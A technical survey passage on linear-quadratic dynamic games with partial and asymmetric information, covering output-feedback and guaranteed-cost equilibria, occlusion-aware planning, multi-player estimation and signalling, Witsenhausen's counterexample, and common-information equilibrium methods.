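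In one test, five agents with different dynamics try to make their outputs agree over a directed network. The algorithm finds gains with a total cost of 26.5, while the agents' thresholds add up to about 58.5. Agent 1, for example, has a cost of 9.7 and a threshold of 13.5. The total cost is 22 per cent above the 21.7 that the agents could achieve by cooperating with full information.

In another test, the state is a single number that both players see. This game has three Nash equilibria, and the best has a total cost 12.5 per cent above the cooperative minimum. Some guaranteed-cost equilibria come within 0.02 per cent of that minimum, but they are not Nash equilibria, so in each of them at least one player could gain by deviating.

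The new definition gives up that possibility. In the last step of the chain, from positions 4, 1 and 0, player 3 minimizes its cost by moving ¾, which gives a cost of 0.56. With a threshold of 0.9, any move between about 0.17 and 1.33 is acceptable. The threshold limits a player's cost, but the only limit on how much the player could reduce that cost by deviating is the cost itself. Roy and Reddy do not report how much the five agents could reduce their costs this way.

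The second inequality still contains the initial state. Roy and Reddy can replace it with $W_i\prec(\delta_i/r^2)I$, which covers every initial state within a distance $r$ of the origin. This requires no probability distribution over initial states, but the thresholds $\delta_i$ must be high enough for the worst initial state in that region. Each player needs only its own readings during the game, although someone who knows the whole system must compute the gains beforehand.

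### Interleaved information

Janani S K and colleagues keep the Nash condition but assume a finite horizon and an initial state that every player knows. The players also know in advance who will see whom at each step. The method uses mathematical program networks, in which each node is an optimisation problem and an arrow from one node to another means that the first problem depends on the second one's solution.

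In a game with $N$ players and $T$ steps, the network has $NT$ nodes. Node $(i,t)$ is player $i$'s problem of minimising its cost from time $t$ to the end. There are two kinds of arrows:

- An arrow from $(i,t)$ to $(i,t+1)$ links each player's choice to its own next choice.
- If player $i$ observes player $j$, an arrow from $(j,t)$ to $(i,t+1)$ makes player $j$ allow for player $i$'s reaction.

With only the first kind, the network represents an open-loop game. If everyone observes everyone, it represents a feedback game.

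Under the paper's rule, there is an arrow of the second kind if player $i$ observes player $j$ at time $t$. But player $j$'s action at $t$ first affects player $j$'s state at $t+1$, and player $i$'s strategy at $t+1$ uses what player $i$ observes then. If the observation pattern changes over time, the arrow should depend on whether player $i$ observes player $j$ at $t+1$. If the pattern is fixed, the two rules give the same arrows.

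The worked example is the three-player cycle described earlier, played over three steps. Each player wants to reach a goal with little effort while keeping set distances from the others. The network has nine nodes and twelve arrows.

The arrows from node $(1,1)$ show the reactions player 1 must anticipate at the first step. Player 3 sees player 1, so it can react at steps 2 and 3. Player 2 sees player 3, so it can respond at step 3 to player 3's first reaction. Player 1 takes all other actions by players 2 and 3 as given, including player 2's action at step 2, because player 2 cannot have seen any effect of player 1's first move by then.

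Each node has first-order conditions, with multipliers on the dynamics, on the player's own later actions and on the other players' reactions. Stacking the conditions for all nodes and working backwards from the last step gives what Janani S K and colleagues call Riccati-like equations. The multipliers on a player's own later actions are zero because the player chooses those actions to minimise its remaining cost, but the multipliers on other players' reactions are generally nonzero.

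The paper gives the derivation without numerical tests, so it reports no gains, paths or costs for the cycle. It also does not specify what player 3 assumes about player 2, whom it cannot see, when $x_1$ differs from its equilibrium value. This assumption affects the slope of player 3's strategy, meaning how much player 3's action changes when $x_1$ does, and that slope appears in player 1's conditions.

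Knowing the initial state lets the players predict what will happen if everyone follows the plan, but it does not settle what they should assume after a deviation. In the chain, suppose player 3 sees player 2 out of place before the last step. If player 3 assumes that player 1 is where the plan put it, the right slope on $x_2$ is ¼. If it assumes that player 1 was already out of place one step earlier and player 2 followed, the right slope is ½. This choice does not affect players 1 and 2, who do not care what player 3 does. In the cycle, however, every player is observed by another player whose reaction matters to it, so different assumptions can lead to different equilibrium paths.

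### Switching between seeing and not seeing

The earlier paper *Game-theoretic Occlusion-Aware Motion Planning* (Gupta and Fridovich-Keil, 2023) handles a simpler pattern, in which either all players see one another or none do. Its method was developed for traffic, where a truck may hide an oncoming car from a driver who wants to overtake. While the view is blocked, the players follow open-loop plans based on the state when the occlusion began. When they can see one another, they use feedback strategies. Zhang and Fisac had already combined open-loop plans and feedback strategies in a two-player zero-sum game, but the computing time grew exponentially. In Gupta and Fridovich-Keil's method, it grows with the cube of the number of state variables.

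The method solves the periods in reverse order, and each period takes its final costs from the period after it. For nonlinear games, it simulates a path, finds the occlusions along it, solves an LQ approximation and takes a small step towards the solution. It repeats these steps until the path converges.

The link between periods is sound when an occlusion ends, because the cost-to-go of the feedback period includes every player's later reactions. When an occlusion begins, the method treats the matrices from the open-loop equations as costs-to-go. These matrices measure how a player's cost changes with the state while the other players' plans stay fixed. But those plans will depend on the state in which the occlusion starts, and players who can still see one another just before it know this.

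In the two-step game where player 1 leads player 2 towards the origin, an occlusion that covers only the last step leaves the equilibrium the same as in the feedback game, because both players know the state when that step begins. Player 1 moves from 14 to 9. With the open-loop matrices, however, player 1 sees no benefit in moving and stays at 14. The method can therefore miss the equilibrium when a period of visibility comes before an occlusion.

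Both driving tests begin with an occlusion, where the link is sound. In the first, a car overtakes a truck while another car approaches, and the truck hides the two cars from each other for about 15 per cent of a typical run. The car overtook successfully in all 75 runs, and the method needed at most 170 iterations. The car's path was less cautious than the open-loop path and less aggressive than the path computed for drivers who could see through the truck. In the second test, two cars approach an intersection with a parked bus between them, and all 94 runs converged within 25 iterations. Gupta and Fridovich-Keil have no proof that the method always converges.

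### What each method assumes, and what a player can infer

The table compares the two main approaches, including Roy and Reddy's substitute.

| | Output-feedback Nash with the structural condition | Guaranteed-cost equilibrium | Interleaved information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |
| Starting state | Any | One given state, or any within a set distance of the origin | One that all players know |
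| Strategy | The same gain at every step, applied to the current reading | The same | May change from step to step, and uses the states currently visible |
| Who sees whom | Fixed | Fixed | May change, but known in advance |
| What a player could save by deviating | Nothing | Possibly a large part of its cost | Nothing from the known start, if the conditions have a solution |

The structural condition fails so often because a strategy has to be optimal from every initial state. Knowing the initial state removes this requirement, but what the players see then matters mainly because it affects how others expect them to react. A designer who knows the initial state only roughly is between these cases and has to choose a distribution of initial states or a worst-case region.

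Neither approach lets a player infer hidden players' positions from the visible players' movements, because that requires comparing successive observations and the strategies use only current ones. In the two-step chain, player 3 could compute $x_1$ before the last step as $2x_2-0.8a_2$ if it remembered player 2's old position $a_2$. Without memory, it can at best use the average relation between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it cannot use even that if its strategy must be right from every starting point.

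In *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023) use the movements of visible agents to infer the behavior of hidden ones. In their example, a green car can see a red car in the next lane, but the red car blocks its view of the crossing traffic. If the red car brakes, something is probably in its way.

The green car records the noisy positions of the visible cars over several steps. It then looks for the paths and cost weights of all cars, visible and hidden, that best fit these records while forming an open-loop Nash equilibrium. Since there may be no hidden cars, it also prepares two plans, one for each possibility. Both plans begin with the same actions and separate only when it predicts it will have a clear view. In simulated traffic, the estimates were accurate for visible and hidden cars, and the car drove more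 safely than with a planner that ignored occlusions.

The inference depends on the red driver seeing what is hidden from the green car. If the red driver's view were also blocked, the red car's speed would carry no information about the crossing traffic.

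## Private noisy measurements and beliefs about beliefs

A player that keeps its past readings can combine them into an estimate of the state. For a single controller, this leads to a simple optimal strategy. But when two players have different readings, the accuracy of each one's estimate depends on the other's actions, and each may gain by influencing what the other believes.

### Estimation and control with one controller

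Suppose a single controller steers the state $x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)+w(t)$ and receives readings $y(t)=Cx(t)+v(t)$, where $w$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian noise. It can track the state with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate $z(t)$ after every reading:

$$z(t+1)=Az(t)+Bu(t)+L\big(y(t)-Cz(t)\big).$$

The terms in $A$ and $B$ predict the next state. The term in $L$ corrects the prediction in proportion to how far the reading was from what the controller expected. The estimation error $e=x-z$ then follows

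$$e(t+1)=(A-LC)\,e(t)+w(t)-Lv(t).$$

The control $u$ cancels because the controller knows its own actions and includes them in the prediction. Its estimate is equally accurate whatever actions it takes, so the best $L$ does not depend on the strategy.

The expected cost splits in a similar way. The error is uncorrelated with the estimate, so $\mathbb E[x^\top Qx]=\mathbb E[z^\top Qz]+\mathbb E[e^\top Qe]$, and the control affects only the part with $z$. The best strategy is therefore $u=Kz$, where $K$ is the gain the controller would use if it could see the state. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. A designer can choose the filter and the gain independently, a result called the separation principle.

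Player 1 in the chain faces a problem of this kind, because it ignores the other players. Suppose its position is subject to a disturbance of variance 1 at every step, and its readings have errors of variance 1. Over a long horizon, its best estimate moves 62 per cent of the way from the prediction to each new reading, and its best move is $-0.618$ times the estimate. It would use the same gain of $-0.618$ if it saw its position exactly. (The two figures agree only because all the variances and cost weights are equal.)

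### Why separation fails with two players

Now let player 2 act on the same system with the strategy $u_2=K_2z_2$, where $z_2$ is an estimate based on its own readings. Player 1 may know the gain $K_2$, but it does not know $z_2$, so it has to guess player 2's action. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, let player 1 use its own estimate $z_1$ in place of $z_2$. Its error is then

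$$e_1(t+1)=(A+B_2K_2-L_1C_1)\,e_1(t)-B_2K_2\,e_2(t)+w(t)-L_1v_1(t).$$

Player 1's own action drops out again, but player 2's gain remains. Player 1 needs to know player 2's strategy to choose its best filter, and player 2's best strategy depends on that filter.

Player 2 can also deliberately change player 1's estimation error. If player 2 adds $\delta$ to its usual control, the state shifts by $B_2\delta$ but player 1's prediction stays the same. Player 1 will then act on an estimate that player 2 has distorted.

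### Moving another player's estimate

If player 3 in the chain remembers where player 2 was, it can work out player 1's old position, as noted earlier. With the strategies for the last step, player 2 goes from $x_2$ to $x_2^+=\frac12x_2+\frac14x_1$, so

$$x_1=4\big(x_2^+-\tfrac12x_2\big).$$

For example, if player 1 is at 4 and player 2 is at 1, player 2 moves to 1½, and the formula gives 4. The formula is correct only if player 2 uses the expected strategy. Player 2 has no reason to change that strategy as long as player 2 does not care about player 3.

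Suppose player 3 moves next and wants to be near player 1, who is at $\frac12x_1$ by then. Player 3 goes halfway to where it thinks player 1 is. Suppose also that player 2's cost falls by $c$ for every unit that player 3 ends further up the line. If player 2 goes $\delta$ further than before, its original cost rises by $\delta^2$. Player 3 then overestimates $x_1$ by $4\delta$ and ends $\delta$ further up, so player 2's best choice is $\delta=c/2$. With $c=1$, player 2 goes to 2 instead of 1½. Player 3 concludes that player 1 started at 6 and moves from 0 to 1½ instead of 1.

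Player 3 knows player 2's cost, so it can work out that the distortion is $c/2$ and subtract it from $x_2^+$ before applying the formula. But its estimate still rises by 4 for every unit that player 2 adds, so player 2's best choice is still $\delta=c/2$. If player 2 stopped distorting its motion, player 3 would underestimate $x_1$. In equilibrium, player 2 incurs an extra cost of $c^2/4$ and player 3 is not misled.

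In game theory, a player signals when their action affects what other players infer. How much a player signals depends on how accurately the others observe the action. Let $v$ be the variance of $x_1$, and suppose player 3 reads $x_2^+$ with an error of variance $v/16$, equal to the variance of player 2's undistorted move. Player 3 then gives the reading half the weight they would give an exact one, and player 2's best distortion falls to $c/4$.

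Player 2 may also want to hide what it knows. Suppose players 2 and 3 start at zero, $x_1$ has variance 1, and player 2 wants player 3 to stay near zero, so $\frac12(x_3^+)^2$ replaces the term in $c$ in player 2's cost. In the linear equilibrium, player 2 moves by a fixed multiple of $x_1$. That multiple was ¼ without the extra cost.

| Standard deviation of player 3's reading error | Player 2's move | Share of the variance of $x_1$ that player 3's reading removes |
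|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.15\,x_1$ | 69% |
| 0.01 | $0.005\,x_1$ | 20% |

Player 3 learns less with the better sensor because player 2 hardly moves. A designer who computed player 3's filter while holding player 2's strategy fixed would predict that player 3 learns more.

### Estimates of estimates

Player 2's actions depend on its estimate of the state, so player 1 benefits from estimating that estimate, and player 2 benefits from estimating what player 1 comes up with. Suppose $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and each player gets one reading of it with an independent error of variance 1. If player 1 reads 4, its estimate of $x$ is 2. It expects player 2's reading to be 2 and knows player 2 will halve that reading, so its estimate of player 2's estimate is 1. Its estimate of player 2's estimate of player 1's estimate is ½, and each further level halves the number again.

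With a single reading, this regress causes no difficulty, because every level is a fixed fraction of that reading and a strategy needs only one number. Over several steps, the levels are no longer multiples of one another. Player 2's filter takes time to respond when the state changes, so player 1 weights past readings differently when estimating player 2's estimate than when estimating the state.

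*Best Response Convergence for Zero-sum Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2025) builds the levels one at a time. Let $n$ be the number of state variables.

1. Player 2 does nothing. Player 1 faces a single-controller problem and keeps an estimate of $n$ numbers.
2. Player 1's estimate now drives its actions, so player 2 has to treat it as part of the system. Player 2's best response is a Kalman filter for the state and for player 1's estimate, which takes $2n$ numbers.
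3. Player 1's best response to this strategy estimates the state and player 2's $2n$ numbers, which makes $3n$.

The sequence never ends. In an equilibrium, each strategy must be a best response to the other. But if player 1 keeps $m$ numbers in memory, player 2's best response generally keeps $m+n$, and player 1's best response to that keeps $m+2n$. No finite $m$ can therefore satisfy the equilibrium condition unless some of the numbers are redundant. If none are, a player may need every reading it has ever received.

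Because of this infinite recursion, Başar warns that equilibrium strategies may be infinite-dimensional. He says that even finding an approximate equilibrium, for instance by limiting the dimension of the strategies, is "a formidable task".

In simulations, however, higher-level beliefs make little difference. Guan, Shames and Summers tested their procedure on 1,000 randomly generated zero-sum games with stable dynamics and a single state variable, and the cost settled within a few rounds every time. They measured how strongly a player's actions can influence each part of the enlarged system and how clearly each part shows up in that player's readings. About three quarters of these measures were below $10^{-5}$, so most of the higher-level beliefs were almost impossible to influence or detect.

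The changes in cost from round to round also measure how close the players are to an equilibrium. After player 2 has responded to player 1's strategy, player 2 has nothing to gain by deviating. When player 1 responds in turn, the drop in player 1's cost is what player 1 could have saved by deviating. Once this drop is small, the strategies are an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with a small $\varepsilon$, even against a deviator who remembers every reading. There is no proof that the procedure always converges.

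A follow-up paper lets players interfere with each other's sensors directly. In Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, player 1's reading is

$$y_1=C_1x+D_2u_2+v_1 ,$$

where part of $u_2$ may be a jamming signal. In the main example, two spacecraft can jam each other's range sensors while one chases the other. A player can then change its opponent's estimate without moving the state, and the opponent cannot subtract the signal because it does not observe $u_2$. The levels of belief multiply in the same way, and again the cost settles after a few rounds.

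### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Each strategy in these procedures is linear in the player's readings. With a single controller, linear strategies are optimal in every LQG problem. In *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968), Hans Witsenhausen showed that they can be suboptimal with two controllers, even if both share the same goal.

The problem has two stages, and the subscripts on $x$ stand for stages. The initial state $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Controller 1 sees $x_0$ exactly and changes the state to $x_1=x_0+u_1$. Controller 2 receives only the noisy reading $y=x_1+n$, where $n$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and changes the state to $x_2=x_1-u_2$. Both want to minimise

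$$\mathbb E\big[k^2u_1^2+x_2^2\big].$$

Controller 1 knows the state, but its action adds to the cost. Controller 2's action adds nothing to the cost, but it does not know the state. In the classic case, with $\sigma=5$ and $k=0.2$, the best pair of linear strategies has a cost of 0.96. If controller 1 instead moves the state to 5 whenever $x_0$ is positive and to $-5$ otherwise, controller 2 can almost always tell the two values apart and bring the state very close to zero. The cost falls to 0.40, nearly all of it from controller 1's action. Controller 1's action is a signal here too, but it helps the other controller.

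Witsenhausen's proof that nonlinear strategies can outperform linear ones covers only some values of $k$ and $\sigma$, as *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies* (2020) emphasises. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, find exactly when linear strategies are optimal. For $\sigma\le\frac12$, they are optimal for every positive $k$. For larger $\sigma$, they are optimal only if $k$ is at or above a threshold, which is about 1.98 at $\sigma=5$ and approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows.

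Below the threshold, Lu and Li prove that no optimal strategy for controller 1 belongs to a broad class of "tame" functions, which includes every function made of finitely many polynomial pieces. Simple strategies may still come close to the optimum. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) studies variants with bounded noise and with disturbances chosen by an adversary. In both, strategies that move the state to one of a set of fixed values can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor and stay within a constant factor of the optimum.

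A problem with a common cost is a special case of a game, so no theorem can guarantee that the best equilibrium of an LQG game with private information is linear. But linear strategies can form an equilibrium. If controller 2's strategy is linear, controller 1 has a quadratic problem whose solution is linear in $x_0$. If controller 1's strategy is linear, $x_1$ is Gaussian and controller 2's best estimate is linear in $y$. The best linear pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even against nonlinear deviations. Neither controller can lower the cost from 0.96 alone, and reaching 0.40 requires both to change their strategies.

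The counterexample also does not settle the zero-sum case, because Controller 1 uses a nonlinear strategy to make the state easier for its partner to estimate, and a player in a zero-sum game has no partner.

### Cutting off the regress

The forward-backward method of Guan and colleagues gives each player an estimate of only $n$ numbers, the same as a single controller would keep. It applies to two-player zero-sum LQG games in which each player has private noisy measurements and both know the model. To stop the regress, they assume that each player takes the other's estimate to be the same as its own:

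$$\mathbb E[z_j\mid z_i]=z_i .$$

They call this a self-projecting belief, and it is usually inaccurate. In the example with one reading each, player 1's best guess of player 2's estimate was only half its own estimate. If player 2's reading had an error variance of $s$, the correct fraction would be $1/(1+s)$. The assumption is therefore nearly right when the opponent's sensor is accurate and badly wrong when it is poor.

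With this assumption, the algorithm alternates between two calculations:

1. The forward pass holds the players' gains fixed. It starts from the initial uncertainty and computes, step by step, the joint covariance of the two players' errors and the best filters.
2. The backward pass holds the filters fixed. It starts from the final cost and works back to find the equilibrium gains, treating the true state and both errors as one state with $3n$ numbers.

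The algorithm repeats the two passes until the gains and filters stop changing. A single controller would need only one pass of each kind, but here each pass depends on the result of the other. Guan and colleagues do not prove that the repetition converges. Both players can run the algorithm in advance because it uses only the shared model. During the game, each player updates its own estimate from its own readings.

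They test an infinite-horizon version on a pursuer and an evader moving in a plane. Each player controls its own acceleration and gets noisy readings of the distance between them in two directions, from which it must also estimate their relative velocity. The pursuer tries to minimize the average cost and the evader tries to maximize it, with a penalty on each player's own effort. The table compares the results from truncated beliefs with those from the best-response procedure, which allows beliefs of any order. It also gives the cost of the ordinary LQG problem, in which the evader does nothing. The weight on the evader's effort varies by row.

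| Sensors | Evader does nothing | Beliefs of any order | Truncated beliefs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 | 1% |
| Pursuer's almost perfect, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 | 9% |
| Pursuer's almost useless, evader's almost perfect | 3.858 | 4.024 | 3.862 | 4% |

(The paper gives the gap in the middle row as 8 per cent, but the costs it lists imply 9.)

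The gaps look small partly because much of the cost would arise without an active evader. In the last row, the evader raises the cost by 0.166 when beliefs can be of any order, but by only 0.004 when they are truncated, so the approximation misses almost all of the evader's effect. In the middle row, a nearly blind evader should have no effect, but it raises the cost when beliefs are truncated. The approximation works well when the sensors are similar, capturing about 90 per cent of the evader's effect.

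A gap in value can also differ from the amount a player could gain by deviating. Suppose two players each choose a number between $-1$ and 1, and player 1 wants the product to be small while player 2 wants it to be large. At the equilibrium both choose zero, so the value is zero. If player 1 chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0, the product is still zero, so there is no gap in value, but player 2 could raise the product to 1 by switching to 1.

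In a zero-sum game, the gap is only a lower bound on what one of the players could gain by deviating, and the actual gain could be much larger. If the pursuer's strategy is fixed, the evader's best response gives a cost at least as high as the value of the game. If we take the figures for beliefs of any order as the values, the evader could gain at least 0.162 in the last row, and the pursuer at least 0.0001 in the middle row. To find the actual gains, one would fix each player's truncated strategy in turn and solve the other's LQG problem, which has eight state variables here. Guan and colleagues instead compare values and average paths, and note that the strategies themselves can differ substantially when the sensors differ.

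They also use the method to compare better steering with better sensing. In the equally noisy case, weakening the pursuer's control in one direction by 30 per cent raises the cost from 0.0029 to 0.0038. Raising the variance of its readings in that direction from 1 to 50 raises the cost to 0.0076. Making its control in that direction 50 per cent stronger than at the start then lowers the cost only to 0.0055.

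### Keeping the beliefs in full

In some games, players can keep exact beliefs and still avoid the regress. The usual solution concept is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies both strategies and beliefs. Each player's strategy must be optimal given the player's beliefs after any possible observations, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Because the strategies and beliefs depend on each other, they normally have to be found together.

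Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, study two players who each see their own state exactly but not the other's. Both see every action. The states follow

$$x_i(t+1)=A_ix_i(t)+B_iu(t)+w_i(t),$$

where $u$ contains both players' actions and the noise terms are independent. Everything player 2 knows about $x_1$ comes from actions that player 1 has also seen. Player 1 can therefore compute player 2's belief about $x_1$ exactly, and player 2 knows this, so neither has to estimate the other's estimate.

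Their solution is a structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which a player's strategy uses only its own current state and the public beliefs about both states. It builds on the general method of *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* (2015). If the strategies are linear in the players' own states, the public beliefs are Gaussian, and a Kalman filter updates their means and covariances. The strategies affect how much the actions reveal. If player 1 in the chain moves by $-0.6x_1$ and everyone sees the move, everyone learns $x_1$, but they would learn nothing if its strategy were never to move. A robot with four state variables and two controls can reveal at most two combinations of its state variables at each step.

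The definition also requires a rule for what players believe after an action that the equilibrium strategy rules out. In the general method, the other players infer nothing about the state from such an action and update their beliefs using only the known dynamics.

The calculation starts at the end of the game and works backwards. At each step, it must find the equilibrium gains for every covariance the players might have at that time, because the covariances depend on strategies at earlier steps. For two robots with four state variables each, the gains are therefore functions of 20 variables. A forward pass from the known initial covariances then selects the gains the players use. Vasal and Anastasopoulos give sufficient conditions for a solution when each action is a single number, but a solution need not exist in general.

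This model leaves out private noisy observations of a shared state, where the regress of beliefs about beliefs is most troublesome. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, study players who each make their own noisy observations of the same hidden quantity. They show that a player's own belief about this quantity, together with a suitable public belief, is enough to describe its beliefs about the other players' beliefs, so the players can use strategies of limited dimension. However, some Kalman filter quantities depend on the observations, so the players cannot compute them before the game, whereas a single controller could.

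Other methods use common information in a way that eliminates signalling, but in the pursuit-evasion games the players share neither readings nor actions. Guan and colleagues know of no exact method that solves such games one stage at a time.

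## What shared and delayed messages make possible

When each player has readings that the others never see, each must form beliefs about the others' beliefs, then beliefs about those, and so on. If the players share their readings, even after a delay, each has to guess only what the others have learned since the last exchange, which can be enough to make the game solvable.

### Measurements that arrive one step late

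In *Two-Criteria LQG Decision Problems with One-Step Delay Observation Sharing Pattern*, Başar (1978) studies two players who control a linear system with Gaussian noise. At time $t$, each player knows both players' readings up to time $t-1$ and its own newest reading $y_i(t)$, but does not see the other player's controls. The players share their newest readings one step later, so each player's private information is always a single reading.

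Let $\bar x(t)$ be the estimate of the state that both players can compute from the shared readings. Player 1's best guess of player 2's newest reading is then the common prediction plus a fixed multiple of the surprise in its own reading. The same holds for guesses about guesses, so one number per reading is enough. Under conditions on the costs, the game has a unique equilibrium, and its strategies have the form

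$$u_i(t)=K_i(t)\,\bar x(t)+M_i(t)\big(y_i(t)-C_i\,\bar x(t)\big).$$

The first term uses what both players know, and the second corrects it for the player's private surprise.

In the chain, suppose each player sees its own position exactly and learns the others' positions one step late, while independent disturbances of variance $w$ move everyone. Before the last step, the strategies are

$$u_2=-\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac14\bar x_1,\qquad u_3=-\tfrac12x_3+\tfrac14\bar x_2+\tfrac18\bar x_1 .$$

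Each player uses the same feedback gains as in the full-information game but applies them to predictions of the others' positions. If a gust has just pushed player 1 from 4 to 8, player 2 still moves by ½, because its prediction does not yet include the gust. If player 2 or player 3 could secretly see all current positions, that player would save $w/16$ on average.

Başar proves uniqueness by holding the strategies at all other times fixed, which leaves a game in which each player acts once. Suppose each action is a single number, player 1 changes its action by $r_1$ for each unit change it expects in player 2's, and player 2 changes its action by $r_2$ for each unit change it expects in player 1's. If $r_1r_2$ is between $-1$ and 1, these adjustments shrink with each round of reasoning about the other player, and the reasoning converges to one pair of actions. Başar also proves that no player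 gains by deviating at several times together.

Başar's *Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* (1978) extends the result to any number of players. It also shows that uniqueness fails if the players share their past controls along with their readings.

A two-step delay is much harder to handle, because player 2 measures the state at time $t$ before it receives player 1's reading from $t-1$. Player 1 has already acted on that reading, and its action has changed the state that player 2 measures. Player 1 can therefore signal through the system faster than it can send a message, as in Witsenhausen's counterexample. Even players with a common cost may then do best with nonlinear strategies, although some zero-sum games with a two-step delay have a unique linear equilibrium.

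### Choosing rules instead of actions

Nayyar and colleagues developed a method that covers delayed sharing and several other information structures, originally for games with finitely many states and actions. *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues, 2014) adapts it to linear systems with Gaussian noise.

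We can split what player $i$ knows at time $t$ into a common part $c(t)$ and a private part $p_i(t)$, and replace each player with a fictitious one who sees only $c(t)$. Because the right action depends on $p_i(t)$, the fictitious player chooses a rule $\rho_i$ rather than an action. The rule assigns an action to every possible value of $p_i(t)$, and the real player then applies it to its own value.

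Nothing is lost in this change, because a strategy that depends on $c(t)$ and $p_i(t)$ is the same thing as a choice of rule for every $c(t)$. The two games have the same equilibria. But the fictitious players all know the same things, so they can solve their game backwards:

1. For each time, describe the common belief, which is the joint distribution of the state and all private parts given $c(t)$. In a linear-Gaussian game it has a mean $m$ and a covariance that the players can compute in advance.
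2. At the last decision time, take every possible $m$ in turn. Each one defines a game in which the players draw their private information from the common belief and act once. Its equilibrium gives the rules and each player's expected cost $V_i(m)$.
3. Move one step back, add the expected value of $V_i$ at the next belief to the current cost, and solve again for every $m$.

Step 3 amounts to the condition

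$$V_{i,t}(m)=\min_{\rho_i}\ \mathbb E\big[g_{i,t}+V_{i,t+1}(m(t+1))\,\big|\,m,\rho_i,\rho_{-i}^*\big]\qquad\text{for every player } i .$$

The result is called a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. With quadratic costs, $V_i$ is quadratic in $m$ and each one-step game can be solved with linear equations. As in Başar's theorem, the equilibrium is unique if the players do not react to each other too strongly.

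### Whether strategies affect the common belief

The method requires that the common belief not depend on the strategies the players have used. If it did, the next belief would depend on which rules each fictitious player thinks the other has chosen, so a backward calculation could not treat $m$ as given.

Gupta and colleagues have a two-step example on which to test this. Subscripts on $x$ stand for times. Player 1 chooses $u$, and player 2 chooses $v_1$ at the same time and $v_2$ one step later:

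$$x_2=x_1+u+v_1+w_1,\qquad x_3=x_2+v_2+w_2 .$$

Player 1's expected cost is $\mathbb E[x_3^2+u^2]$ and player 2's is $\mathbb E[x_3^2+v_1^2+v_2^2]$. Before the first moves, player 1 gets a noisy reading $y_1$ of $x_1$ and player 2 gets a reading $y_2$. They exchange these readings before the second step, when player 2 also gets a private reading of $x_2$. The starting state and all the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

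If the players exchange their first controls too, the common estimate of $x_2$ is

$$m=\tfrac13(y_1+y_2)+u+v_1 .$$

Every player knows every term on the right, so the players' strategies don't affect the estimate and the assumption holds. The assumption fails if the controls stay private. Suppose $y_1=3$, $y_2=0$ and player 2 does not move. The estimate is 0.75 if player 1's strategy is to move by $-0.085y_1$, but 1 if its strategy is to stay put. Player 1 could therefore secretly change its strategy and leave player 2 with a wrong belief. Gupta and colleagues describe the assumption as requiring common information "rich enough" to prevent such deception. Players with a common cost don't need the assumption, because they can agree on strategies beforehand and none of them gains by deceiving the others.

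Başar's theorem still gives a unique equilibrium when the controls are private. Gupta and colleagues state that its strategies are the same as with shared controls, but the optimality conditions give different ones. If player 1 falls short by one unit and player 2 sees this, player 2 makes up half a unit in the second step. If player 2 can detect the shortfall only through its noisy reading of $x_2$, it makes up $\frac27$ of a unit. Player 1 therefore makes a larger move, $-0.112y_1$ instead of $-0.085y_1$.

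Players do not always need to share every reading. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, each player has a local state that the other never sees. Each local state depends on a shared state, the players' controls and fresh noise, but not on its own previous value. Since both players see the shared state and all controls, the common belief about the local states does not depend on strategies.

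The positions in the chain do persist, so if they are private but everyone sees the moves, the common belief depends on the players' strategies, as in the signalling games described earlier. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2015) deals with such games by combining common information with perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

### Equilibria that the method misses

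When the two players in the example share their controls, the common-information method finds one equilibrium, but there are infinitely many others. Let $u^*(y_1)$ be player 1's equilibrium move, and suppose player 2's second move is

$$v_2=-\tfrac12\hat x_2+\lambda\big(u-u^*(y_1)\big),$$

where $\hat x_2$ is its best estimate of $x_2$. If player 1 does as expected, the last term is zero and player 2 makes its best move. If player 1 falls short and $\lambda$ is positive, the term pushes the state further from zero. The costs in the table follow from the paper's formulas. (Its printed costs for $\lambda=0$, 1.832 and 2.092, leave out the effort of the first moves.)

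| First controls | $\lambda$ | Player 1's first move | Player 2's first move | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | – | $-0.112y_1$ | $-0.148y_2$ | 1.849 | 2.120 |
| Shared | 0 | $-0.085y_1$ | $-0.153y_2$ | 1.846 | 2.138 |
| Shared | 1 | $-0.185y_1$ | $-0.136y_2$ | 1.876 | 2.079 |
| Shared | Very large | $-0.455y_1$ | $-0.091y_2$ | 2.197 | 2.013 |

The method finds only $\lambda=0$. It misses the other equilibria because their strategies depend on $u$ and $y_1$ separately, although these affect the future only through $m$. More generally, it misses any equilibrium in which a player reacts to common information not captured in the common belief, such as proof that someone broke a rule.

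These threats resemble those in Başar's noise-free counterexample, but here disturbances in the state do not remove them. Player 2 sees player 1's reading and control, and in equilibrium the control is an exact function of the reading. In a zero-sum game the omission does not affect the costs, because all equilibria have the same value.

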